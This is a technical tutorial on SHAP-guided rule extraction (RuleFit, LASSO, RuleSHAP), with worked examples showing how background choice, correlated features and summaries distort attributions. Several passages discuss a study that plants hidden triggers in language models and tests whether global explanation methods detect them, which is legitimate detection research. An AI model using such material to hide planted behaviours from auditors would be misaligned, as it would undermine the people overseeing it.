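# Extracting global rules from a model with SHAP values, and judging what the rules show

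## What a SHAP-based rule extraction takes in and gives out

Rule extraction explains a trained machine-learning model by building a second, simpler model out of if-then rules that behaves as much like the first as possible. The first model, often a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, is called a black-box model because the method uses only its inputs and outputs. SHAP-based rule extraction also computes SHAP values (short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations"), which measure how much each input feature, such as a person's age or the length of a text, contributed to the model's individual outputs. It uses these values to guide which features the rules mention.

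The method needs a model that returns an output for any input, a sample of inputs to run through it, and a set of reference values, called the background, to stand in for features that SHAP treats as absent. It produces a list of rules, usually with a weight on each. A rule pairs a conjunction of conditions with an output or a change in output. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give a rule in which the odds of frequenting bars and night clubs go up for people who are at least 18 and under 34, are single or living with a partner unmarried, and rent their home. A rule "fires" on the inputs that meet its conditions, and its coverage is the share of inputs on which it fires.

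### Imitating the model, not the world

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* defines the task for neural networks in a way that is still useful. The task is to take a trained network and its training data and produce a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs the same way the network does.

This kind of explanation is global. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as why a lender's model turned down an applicant, and may be useless for the next applicant. Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, define a global method as one that takes the model and a data set and returns one comprehensible predictor, while a local method also takes a specific record and returns an explanation for it. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020)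 distinguishes the two by whether the explanation is fitted to the whole training set or to a neighbourhood of one input. In practice, then, "over all inputs" means over all the inputs in some sample. If the model behaves oddly in a region where the sample has very few inputs, a global explanation can miss this and still look excellent.

The simpler model is a surrogate, trained on the black-box model's outputs rather than the true answers. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects everyone under 25. A rule list fitted to actual repayments would not contain this rule, because young applicants do repay, so it would describe the model badly even if it described borrowers fairly well. A list fitted to the model's decisions would probably include the age rule. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, argue more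 generally that training the surrogate on the predicted labels can substantially improve its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the black-box model's.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ. On a data set of DNA promoters, Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees predicted the true class 87.6% of the time and agreed with the network 85.7% of the time. The trees were respectable predictors, but they misdescribed the network's output in about one case in seven.

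A second advantage of using the model's outputs is that the model can label any number of new inputs. In an ordinary decision tree, the lower branches depend on the few training examples that reach them. Craven and Shavlik instead generated new inputs that satisfied the conditions higher in the tree and used the network to label them, so that each choice of branch was based on at least 1,000 instances.

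### What a SHAP value measures

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP values from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint cost or payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output for one input. Write $F$ for the set of features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The share of feature $i$ is

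$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all features. A SHAP value is therefore the average of this change over all possible orderings.

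A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so $v(S)$ must define how to handle the features outside $S$. The simplest definition keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and sets the rest to their background values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead averages the model's output over the values the absent features might take, given the values of the present ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that such choices can produce very different attributions for the same model.

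Take a model with two inputs that outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and otherwise 0. The input to explain is (1,1) and the background is (0,0). With no feature present the output is 0. With only $x_1$ present the model receives (1,0) and still outputs 0, and likewise for $x_2$ alone. With both it outputs 1. There are two orders, each with weight one half:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\,(1-0)=0.5$$

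By symmetry $\phi_2$ is also 0.5. The two shares add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at (1,1) and the output at the background. The shares always add up to this difference, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

The result is sensible, but it isn't specific to "and". Compare two other models at the same input with the same background.

| Model | Output at (0,0) | at (1,0) | at (0,1) | at (1,1) | SHAP values at (1,1) | SHAP values at (1,0) |
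|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

At (1,1), all three models have identical attributions, with half the credit going to each feature. These attributions alone can't show whether a model requires both features, requires either one, or adds them up. The last column distinguishes the models because it shows how the attributions change from input to input. A rule extractor may be able to recover conditions from these changes, but reducing the attributions to one importance score per feature loses most of that information.

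### From trees to weighted rules

Conditions come from decision trees. A tree sorts inputs by threshold tests, and each path from the top node (the root) to an end node (a leaf) is a rule. The tests along the path make up the if-part, and the leaf supplies the then-part. For the "and" model, a tree can test $x_1>0.5$ first and, if that holds, test $x_2>0.5$. This tree has three leaves, and the path to the leaf where both tests hold gives the rule "if $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.5$, then 1".

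Friedman and Popescu go further in the method they call RuleFit and take a rule from every node below the root, including the ones halfway down. A tree with $t$ leaves then yields $2(t-1)$ rules, four in this case:

- $r_1$: $x_1\le 0.5$
- $r_2$: $x_1>0.5$
- $r_3$: $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2\le 0.5$
- $r_4$: $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.5$

Each $r_k$ is a function with the value 1 where the rule fires and 0 where it doesn't.

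A single tree is a poor source of rules because every rule taken from it includes the root's test. Gradient boosting, described in *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001), produces many trees. It fits each new tree to the error left by the sum of the earlier trees, then adds only a fraction of the new tree's prediction to that sum. If the target is 1, the sum so far is 0 and the first tree predicts exactly 1, a fraction of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.9 for the later trees. Friedman and Popescu found that a very small fraction, about 0.01, worked best. They also grow each tree on a different random subsample, which makes the trees, and therefore the rules, less alike.

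A tree with $L$ leaves can give rules of up to $L-1$ conditions, so a tree with two leaves gives only single-condition rules. No weighted sum of single-condition rules on $x_1$ and $x_2$ can reproduce their logical "and". Using only large trees would leave few short rules, so Friedman and Popescu draw each tree's size at random around a chosen average.

By now there are thousands of rules, most of them near-copies or noise. The tool for thinning them out is LASSO, the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator" introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996). It is linear regression with a limit, or equivalently a penalty, on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the simplest case, where the predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, LASSO moves every ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero.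 With a shift of 0.2, coefficients of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.1 and 0, which removes the third predictor from the model. Ridge regression, an older method that penalises squared coefficients, would multiply all three by the same factor, so the third would shrink but stay in the model.

RuleFit puts these pieces together. With $f$ for the black-box model, its fitting step as a surrogate is

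$$\min_{a,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}L\Big(f(x_i),\ a_0+\sum_{k}a_k r_k(x_i)+\sum_{j}b_j\,l_j(x_{ij})\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_k|a_k|+\sum_j|b_j|\Big)$$

$L$ is a loss such as squared error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The terms $l_j$ are the original features with extreme values clipped. Friedman and Popescu include them because approximating a straight-line dependence would otherwise take many step-shaped rules. Their paper uses the true answer $y_i$ where this formula has $f(x_i)$. RuleFit is a prediction method, and it becomes a surrogate only when $f(x_i)$ replaces $y_i$.

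The "and" model is small enough to solve by hand. Use the four inputs once each, the four rules above, squared error, no linear terms and $\lambda=0.3$. The minimum is at

$$0.05+0.8\,r_4$$

which gives 0.85 at (1,1) and 0.05 everywhere else. The other three rules have coefficients of exactly zero. They could have done the job, because $r_2-r_3$ is the same function as $r_4$, but that version has coefficients of total size 2 where $r_4$ alone needs 1, and the penalty settles it. The price is some shrinkage: the surrogate outputs 0.85 where the model outputs 1. At $\lambda=1.5$ even $r_4$ drops out and a constant remains.

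This overlap also affects how to read the output. In a list of classification rules, two rules that fire on the same input may name different classes, so the list needs a way to settle the conflict. RuleFit instead adds the coefficients of all the rules that fire. Each coefficient is therefore a change in output on top of whatever the other rules contribute, and reading one rule alone can mislead. Friedman and Popescu warn that a rule with two features in it doesn't prove that the features interact in the model. For example, if $r_3$ and $r_4$ each have a coefficient of 1, their sum is $r_2$, which doesn't depend on $x_2$.

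The list of rules can also be too long to read. In Friedman and Popescu's simulations, 500 trees with six leaves each gave 5,000 rules, and about 10% of these kept a non-zero coefficient. That is sparse for a statistical model, but it still leaves 500 rules. The usual way of setting $\lambda$ doesn't help much, because it aims for the lowest prediction error regardless of the list's length. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) reports a later implementation that was both sparser and more accurate than the original on four benchmark data sets, so part of the excess was due to the software. I don't expect that improvement to be enough to reduce hundreds of rules to a readable page.

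Readers therefore depend on a ranking, and RuleFit ranks a rule by $|a_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$, where $a_k$ is its coefficient and $s_k$ is its coverage. A rule with coefficient 0.8 scores 0.35 if it fires on a quarter of the inputs and 0.08 if it fires on one in a hundred. This ranking is reasonable for predicting the average case, but it can hide the relevant rule from someone looking for a rare condition that changes the model's behaviour a lot.

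### Why combine the two

*Rule vs. SHAP* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) describes rules as easy to understand but hard to scale, and SHAP as able to handle large models and data sets but further from the way people reason. Ramon and colleagues likewise note that on text and behavioural data, a faithful rule set can run to hundreds or thousands of rules. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) ran RuleFit on five language models and got between 1,096 and 2,489 rules per model across all the outputs studied. On the same models, SHAP ranked the features but gave no thresholds or conjunctions.

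The "and" example shows why it can help to combine SHAP with a tree learner. The learner picks one test at a time by its immediate benefit, so a feature that matters only in combination with another may look weak. Its SHAP value at (1,1) is still 0.5, because the average over orders includes the one where the other feature is already in place. SHAP can therefore point the learner to features worth trying together, and the learner finds the thresholds. If SHAP gives credit to the wrong features, though, the rules will be wrong too. Sovrano's combination, RuleSHAP, produced only 12.4% fewer rules than RuleFit in total, so any gain must come mostly from which rules it ranks highest.

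SHAP-based rule extraction combines older methods. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, dates from the mid-1990s and only needed to query a network, while many extraction methods of the time required a special architecture or training procedure. LASSO appeared in 1996 and gradient boosting in 2001, and RuleFit combined boosted trees with LASSO in 2008. SHAP followed in 2017. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2019) presented SHAP-FOLD, one of the early SHAP-to-rule learners, which searches for sets of feature values that have high SHAP values across many examples and turns them into rules. RuleSHAP, from 2025, instead keeps RuleFit's trees and LASSO and uses SHAP weights in both.

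## Computing the attributions and summarising them

Extracting rules from SHAP values first requires choosing the function to explain, the algorithm that estimates the values, the background data, the treatment of correlated features, and the formula that combines the local values into one number per feature. Software uses defaults for most of these if the analyst does not choose. Each choice can change which features the rule learner is more likely to use.

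### The function to explain

A classifier offers at least three functions. It computes a score, often in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no"), turns the score into a probability, and compares the probability with a cut-off to give a label. Take a model with two binary features and log-odds of $-3+2x_1+2x_2$:

| Function | at (0,0) | at (1,0) or (0,1) | at (1,1) |
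|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Label, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The features' effects add up in log-odds, but in probabilities $x_1$ raises the output by 0.22 when $x_2$ is absent and by 0.46 when it is present. The label is the "and" of the two features, so rules extracted from the labels will contain a conjunction, while rules extracted from the log-odds will contain two separate conditions. Both are correct, so a rule list is ambiguous unless it states which function it describes.

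The function being explained can also change by accident. When a model takes a lot of compute to run, an analyst may fit a second model that takes less to the first one's outputs, then compute SHAP values on the second. Those values describe the second model, including its mistakes. Other software applies SHAP to the rules themselves. The R package pre, which fits RuleFit-style ensembles, has a function in *R/shap.R* that computes SHAP values for the finished ensemble. These values help with reading overlapping rules, but they can't guide the extraction because they are computed after it.

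### The explainer and the background

An exact SHAP value needs the model's output for every subset of features. That is 2,048 subsets per input with 11 features, and over a billion with 30. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026), who tested five explanation methods on problems with known correct explanations, report that exact methods become infeasible beyond ten features. The practical limit depends on how much computation each evaluation takes. A laptop can do 2,048 table lookups almost instantly, but explaining 4,000 inputs to a language model with 11 features each would take more than eight million queries.

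Most work therefore uses an approximation. KernelSHAP evaluates the model on a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Sovrano uses the permutation explainer for RuleSHAP. It draws a random order of the features, starts from the background, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. It attributes to each feature the change in output that its switch causes, and averages these changes over several orders. One order of 11 features takes 12 evaluations.

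This saving can make the permutation explainer under-represent interactions among many features, as Sovrano acknowledges. Consider a model that outputs 1 only if three binary features are all 1. The output changes only when the last feature is added, so each order gives all the credit to that feature. Averaging the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5 instead of the true values of one third each, so $x_2$ looks irrelevant even though the model can't output 1 without it. Using more orders fixes this. A simple safeguard is to repeat the calculation with new random seeds, adding orders until the ranking stops changing.

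Averaging over more feature orders does not remove the effect of the background, because the background defines what the input is compared with. For the two-feature "and" model at (1,1), a background of (0,0) gives each feature a SHAP value of 0.5. With (1,0) as the background, $x_1$ already has its final value, so its SHAP value is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 1. With (1,1), both values are 0. Averaging the results over all four possible inputs as backgrounds gives 0.375 for each feature. All of these are correct SHAP values for the same model and input, and the right background depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone studying why a lender's model rejects applicants might use accepted applicants as the background, so that each rejected applicant is compared with people the model accepted.

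When the background is a population, the analyst must also decide how to draw the absent features from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define the two usual options. With $S$ for the present features and $\bar S$ for the absent ones, they are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

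Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional version. The marginal version ignores any dependence between the features whose values are fixed and the remaining features, so the two versions agree if the features are independent. *R/shap.R* computes marginal values, and the package shapr computes conditional ones in R and Python. *README reproduce* is a guide to the examples in the shapr paper.

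### Correlated features

Real features are rarely independent. In the simplest case of dependence, one feature exactly duplicates another, and even this changes the ranking. Suppose a lender's model outputs $0.6\,x_{\text{age}}+0.4\,x_{\text{income}}$, where the two features are binary and independent, each is 1 for half the applicants, and the background is 0. The average absolute SHAP value is 0.3 for age and 0.2 for income, so age ranks first with 60% of the total.

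Now suppose the data set gains an exact copy of the age column. The lender retrains the model, which relies equally on both age columns and outputs $0.3\,x_{\text{age}}+0.3\,x_{\text{copy}}+0.4\,x_{\text{income}}$. Its prediction for every applicant is the same as before, but each age column now scores 0.15 and income is first with 0.2. A tool that picks the top feature would therefore switch from age to income.

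If the retrained model had ignored the copy, marginal SHAP values would give 0.3 to age and nothing to the copy. Conditional SHAP values would give 0.15 to each, because knowing either column reveals the other, so they would credit a feature that the model never uses. Computing marginal values avoids this by running the model on impossible applicants whose two age columns differ, but the training data doesn't determine the model's output for them.

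The usual remedy is to group correlated features and treat each group as a single player. Following the SHAP documentation, Sovrano forms the groups by hierarchical clustering, based on how the features depend on one another in relation to the target. In the example, the two age columns together get 0.3 and rank first again. A rule learner still needs a weight for each feature. Dividing the group's 0.3 between the copies would recreate the problem, so it is safer to give each copy the group's full weight and let the learner choose between them.

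Correlation between features deserves more attention than the choice of explainer. In Alkhonini and Fkih's tests, it affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. At high correlation, MAPLE, which isn't based on Shapley values, did better than the Shapley-based methods.

### One number per feature

The extraction now has a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The common summary takes the average size of each column, ignoring signs. With $\phi_{ij}$ for the SHAP value of feature $j$ at input $i$ and $m$ inputs,

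$$I_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|$$

Without the absolute values, a feature that raises half the outputs and lowers the other half would score zero.

RuleSHAP adds the standard deviation of the sizes $|\phi_{ij}|$ to their mean, then divides by the total over all features so that the weights sum to 1. Sovrano reports that the mean plus the standard deviation ranked the features of planted triggers (conditions built into a model's behaviour on purpose) higher than the mean or the maximum did. A small example suggests why. Feature A has SHAP values of size 0.2 on every input. Feature B has size 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere. The means are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so A ranks higher by the mean. The standard deviations are 0 and 0.3, so the sums are 0.2 and 0.4, and B ranks higher. Sovrano describes the sum as capturing the upper bound of a feature's importance, but B's sum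 is well below its largest value of 1. If B had size 1 on only one input in a hundred, its sum would drop to 0.11 and A would rank higher again.

All such summaries discard the way the values vary from input to input, which the previous section found to be what distinguishes "and" from "or". The loss shows up clearly when "exclusive or" joins the comparison. That model outputs 1 if exactly one of its features is 1. Each row below covers the four possible inputs, once each:

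| Model | SHAP value of $x_1$ at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), background (0,0) | Mean size, background (0,0) | Mean size, all four inputs as background | Normalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| or | 0, 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| exclusive or | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The means for $x_2$ are the same by symmetry. With (0,0) as the background, the means differ between the three models only because the models output 1 on different numbers of inputs (one, three and two of the four, respectively). This difference disappears when all four inputs are used as the background. Normalising also removes it, and adding the standard deviation doesn't help distinguish the models because it adds the same amount to both features. A rule learner can use the weights to select $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it has to determine from the model's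 outputs whether the model requires both, either or exactly one.

The direction of an effect is lost too. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can be the most important one by average SHAP size and still have no overall direction. Their proof uses two independent features and the function

$$f(X_1,X_2)=a\,\big(X_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\big)+c\,X_2$$

where $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. Because the function is a sum of separate terms, each feature's SHAP value is just its own term. Making $a$ large enough puts $X_1$ first. But the best-fitting straight line through the outputs has a slope of exactly zero in $X_1$, because a rise on one side of zero matches a rise on the other.

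For example, let $X_1$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $X_2$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and set $a=3$ and $c=1$. The SHAP value of $X_1$ is 1 when $X_1$ is −1 or 1, and −2 when $X_1$ is 0, so its mean absolute value is 1.33. For $X_2$ the mean absolute value is 1. The slopes are 0 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$, so ranking the features by slope reverses the importance ranking.

Kim and colleagues respond by using the SHAP ranking only to choose features. They then fit a linear model to the black-box model's outputs on those features and print its coefficients beside the importance scores. In the example, their table would correctly show that $X_1$ matters and has no linear direction, but not that the output is high at both ends of $X_1$'s range. Two rules, one for $X_1>0.5$ and one for $X_1<-0.5$, would show this, which is a good reason to follow the ranking with rules instead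 of a linear model.

### Turning a language model into a table

So far the features have been columns of numbers. A language model takes text, and perturbing the text word by word produces an unmanageable number of combinations. RuleSHAP avoids this by describing each topic, and the model's explanation of it, with a few scores. (An unrelated method has the same name: Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity by integrating Bayesian regression*, use it for a framework that finds risk and protective factors in healthcare data.)

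Sovrano starts with a large set of topics related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and asks the language model under study to explain each one. On the input side, the same model rates each topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, and the pipeline divides the rating by 5. The model judges how text on the web usually discusses the topic:

- how conceptually dense and how technically complicated it is
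- how common, how socially controversial and how unambiguous it is
- how much it varies between regions and over time, and how many disciplines it spans
- how positive, how negative and how neutral the tone is

A rule with the condition "commonality at most 0.5" therefore applies to topics that this model rates as uncommon. The rating may not match how common the topic actually is on the web. This does little harm here, because the aim is to connect the model's own beliefs to its behaviour. However, the same topic can satisfy the rule for one model and fail it for another.

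Seven measures describe the output, and each is a separate function to explain. Four don't depend on a language model's judgement: the length in characters, the Gunning-Fog index (a formula for how hard prose is to read), and the sentiment and subjectivity scores from two publicly available classifiers. The other three are a language model's ratings of framing, information overload and oversimplification, which Sovrano treats as supplementary and interprets only where they agree with the first four. With no behaviour planted, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated child marriage 1 out of 5 for positivity and 4 for negativity, and its explanation had a sentiment score of −0.776. It rated Zumba 4 for positivity and 2 for negativity, and that explanation had a sentiment score of 0.486.

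Some of these measures are linked because of how they are computed. The pipeline splits a long explanation into chunks of about 400 tokens, scores each chunk with the subjectivity classifier, and keeps the highest score. If each chunk independently had a 10% chance of a high score, an explanation of five chunks would have a 41% chance of getting one. A rule about subjectivity could therefore partly reflect length.

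The scores also leave out a lot, so two topics with identical ratings can get quite different explanations. The method assumes that this doesn't happen much. As a safeguard, Sovrano collects many topics and tests whether input and output scores are associated, using distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. For a planted rule connecting interdisciplinary topics to hard-to-read prose, the correlation ranged from 0.058 to 0.851 across five language models, and every value was statistically significant. With thousands of topics, however, even a very weak association can be significant. At 0.058, the interdisciplinarity score is a very poor predictor of readability, even though the rule was planted.

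### Explaining recorded answers

SHAP needs outputs for combinations of feature values that may not occur in the data. With a table of loan applicants, the software can create any missing row and run the model on it. Here it would need a new topic that the language model rates exactly as required, for example as common and controversial, with all other ratings at the minimum, and there is no dependable way to write one. For each combination, Sovrano therefore finds a topic in the collection with the closest ratings and uses its recorded output, without querying the language model again.

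On this description, the function that the SHAP values explain is a nearest-neighbour lookup. For output measure $k$ and a made-up rating vector $\hat u$,

$$g_k(\hat u)=v_{j^*k},\qquad j^*=\arg\min_j\lVert\hat u-u_j\rVert_2$$

where $u_j$ holds the ratings of topic $j$ and $v_{jk}$ is the recorded value of measure $k$ for the explanation of that topic. The language model supplied every number in the table, but the attributions describe the table. Anyone repeating the work should confirm in the released code that the explainer receives this lookup and not a model fitted to the scores, because the two can give different values. The paper also allows for several equally near topics and uses one of them, so the rule for breaking ties can matter too.

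The lookup is accurate when the collection has a close match for every combination, and it can mislead badly when it does not. Suppose a language model writes 300 words about any topic with commonality above 0.5 and 50 words about any other, whatever the positivity. The collection has three topics:

| Commonality | Positivity | Words recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 300 |
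| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 |

To explain the topic in the first row, SHAP needs the length for an uncommon but positive topic, at about (0.2, 1.0). The closest match is the second row, so the lookup returns 300 words, but the language model would have written 50. The second row is also the closest match for a common topic with minimal positivity, and 300 is correct there. The lookup therefore returns 50 words with neither feature present and 300 in the other three cases, so SHAP attributes 125 words each to commonality and positivity. The correct values are 250 for commonality and 0 for positivity, because the model ignores positivity. The error arises because the two features are correlated in the collection.

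Sovrano relies on redundancy to prevent this. A statistical power calculation gave a target of about 60 topics for each level of each property, and after near-duplicates were removed, the collection for each language model held between 4,180 and 10,544 topics. This covers each property separately, but eleven properties with five levels each have almost 49 million combinations, and the largest collection contains at most 0.02% of them. Many combinations are too implausible to matter much for describing the model's ordinary behaviour. However, SHAP constantly uses implausible combinations, because it sets absent features to their background values regardless of the other features' values.

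Sovrano lists robustness to this substitution among the properties the paper evaluates. Such checks can measure how far the substitutes lie from the combinations they replace, and how much the results change with a different choice of neighbour. They can't show what the language model would have written about a topic with the missing ratings. A stronger test would be to write new topics aimed at the emptiest regions, have the model rate and explain them, and compare the lengths and tones of its explanations with the lookup's answers.

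The background makes the gaps harder to avoid. Sovrano sets every feature slightly below its lowest observed value, reasoning that each rating measures how much of a property is present, so the minimum naturally represents "absent". With all eleven features at the minimum, the background describes a topic whose coverage is not positive, negative or neutral, so the lookup has to replace it with a real topic as the baseline. Each topic's SHAP values then add up to the difference between its output and the baseline topic's output. If the baseline topic has an unusually long explanation, the attributions for length shift throughout the collection.

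There is a further consequence for conditions that require a *low* rating. One of the planted triggers in Sovrano's experiments calls for long explanations when a topic has low commonality and at least moderate positivity. Reduce both ratings to 0 or 1, use the minimum (0,0) as the background, and give the model an output of 1 when commonality is 0 and positivity is 1:

| Input (commonality, positivity) | Output | SHAP value of commonality | SHAP value of positivity |
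|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Commonality's attribution is zero on the only input where the rule fires, because the topic is already uncommon in the background. The attribution's average size is 0.125, against 0.375 for positivity. RuleSHAP's formula gives the two features weights of 30% and 70%, although the rule depends on both conditions equally. With all four inputs as the background, the weights would be equal. An easy precaution is to compute the attributions again with the background at the *maximum* and re-examine any feature whose weight rises sharply.

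Several of the eleven ratings also overlap. Sovrano treats positivity and negativity as opposites, so positivity above 0.6 means the same as negativity below 0.6. Without grouping, SHAP would divide credit between them, much as it did between the two age columns.

### Objections to Shapley values as importance

Some researchers doubt that Shapley values measure importance at all, even with a perfect estimator and a sensible background. Günther and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2020) for cases where the values misrepresent features' contributions because the features depend on one another in complex ways. The duplicated column is the simplest example, because both ways of handling it have an undesirable result. Günther and colleagues also cite Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who show that in general settings, feature attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties.

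Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions the model could be to a less complex set, where complexity means how well functions from the set can match random labels. They show that, by this standard, the SHAP values at a single input are not informative about decision trees in general, but are informative if the trees are known to be shallow. In the previous section, for example, three models had identical values at (1,1), so the values at that input could not distinguish them.

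An objection associated with Huang and Marques-Silva goes to the meaning of the numbers. A feature that fully determines an output can have a SHAP value of zero while a feature with no bearing on it gets a non-zero one. Two binary features are enough to produce this. Let a model output 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it outputs 0 if $x_2=1$ and 4 if $x_2=0$. Use all four inputs as the background and explain the input (1,1), where the output is 1. As long as $x_1$ stays at 1, changing $x_2$ does nothing. The average output is 1.5 with no feature present, 1 with only $x_1$, 0.5 with only $x_2$, and 1 with both:

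$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5$$

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the reverse of the correct answer to "which feature settles this output?" Marques-Silva has nevertheless kept working on feature attribution, as in his talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution: From SHAP to nuSHAP* (Marques-Silva, 2026).

This objection seems less serious for rule extraction. Kim and colleagues call SHAP a "model-aware screening mechanism", which also describes its role in RuleSHAP. The SHAP weights only influence which features the trees and the LASSO favour, and the rules still have to fit the recorded outputs. Screening does not require a correct measure of importance, as long as the relevant features keep enough weight for the learner to try them. In the example above, the mean absolute SHAP values over all four inputs are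 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ keeps a third of the weight even though its SHAP value at (1,1) is zero. A learner with those weights can still find the rule "if $x_1=1$, then 1".

The reply is weaker for features that the summary pushes close to zero. A strict cut-off, such as the top $k$ features in Kim and colleagues' table, removes them permanently. RuleSHAP's weights only make them less likely to appear, which is safer. Even so, a condition can start at a serious disadvantage if it matters on one input in a hundred, requires a low rating or has a near-duplicate among the features, and more than one of these can apply at once. Sovrano says that the theoretical case for the weighting fails if the SHAP values are uninformative or misleading, and that tests of recovery and fidelity are therefore necessary. Running the rule learner again with equal weights is also useful, because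 any strong new rule that appears is one the screening had hidden.

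## Using SHAP weights inside a rule learner: RuleSHAP

RuleSHAP works in the same order as RuleFit, growing trees first and fitting a LASSO afterwards, and it uses the SHAP weights in both stages. It runs once for each output measure, in five steps:

1. Compute one weight per feature from the SHAP values.
2. Grow boosted trees, drawing the feature for each level of a tree at random in proportion to the weights.
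3. Turn the paths through the trees into candidate rules.
4. Fit a LASSO to the candidates, with a lighter penalty on rules whose features have high weights.
5. Rank the rules that keep a non-zero coefficient by the size of that coefficient.

The weight in the first step is the one from the previous section, written here for $d$ features:

$$\rho_j=\operatorname{mean}_i|\phi_{ij}|+\operatorname{sd}_i|\phi_{ij}|,\qquad \bar\rho_j=\frac{\rho_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho_k}$$

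After this step RuleSHAP no longer uses the individual SHAP values.

Sovrano used these settings for the eleven topic ratings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 300 | The same condition gets many chances to appear |
| Maximum depth | 5 | A rule has at most five conditions |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | Even if every tree predicted the remaining error exactly, 5% of it would be left at the end |
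| Topics per tree | A random 80% | The trees differ from one another |
| Minimum child weight | 4 | With squared error, every node holds at least four topics |
| Features per level | 1 of 11 | The SHAP weights determine which feature the tree tests |
| LASSO penalty | Best of 100 candidates by three-fold cross-validation | Prediction error on held-out topics sets the length of the list |

### Drawing one feature per level

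RuleSHAP builds its trees with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library. At each node, XGBoost normally searches all the features for the best split. RuleSHAP sets the share of features available at each level to $1/d$, so only one is available, and passes the $\bar\rho_j$ to XGBoost as the probabilities of drawing each feature. XGBoost then searches only for the best threshold on the drawn feature.

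Anyone repeating this should check the column-sampling setting, because XGBoost makes all features available by default, and the weights then have no effect. A user with a related confusion was told in *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, a thread on the XGBoost forum, that the weights are a probability distribution for sampling columns and don't penalize features.

Restricting the choice to one feature can help with combinations that an ordinary tree misses. For example, the "exclusive or" model outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 on its four inputs, so the squared error around the mean is 1. Splitting on $x_1$ leaves one 0 and one 1 on each side, so the error stays at 1 until a second split on $x_2$ brings it down to 0. Because the first split doesn't reduce the error, an ordinary tree would choose an irrelevant feature that reduces it slightly by chance over $x_1$. If the draw picks $x_1$ for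 the first level, the irrelevant feature isn't available. On a real sample, the split on $x_1$ will usually reduce the error a little by chance, which is normally enough for XGBoost to keep it.

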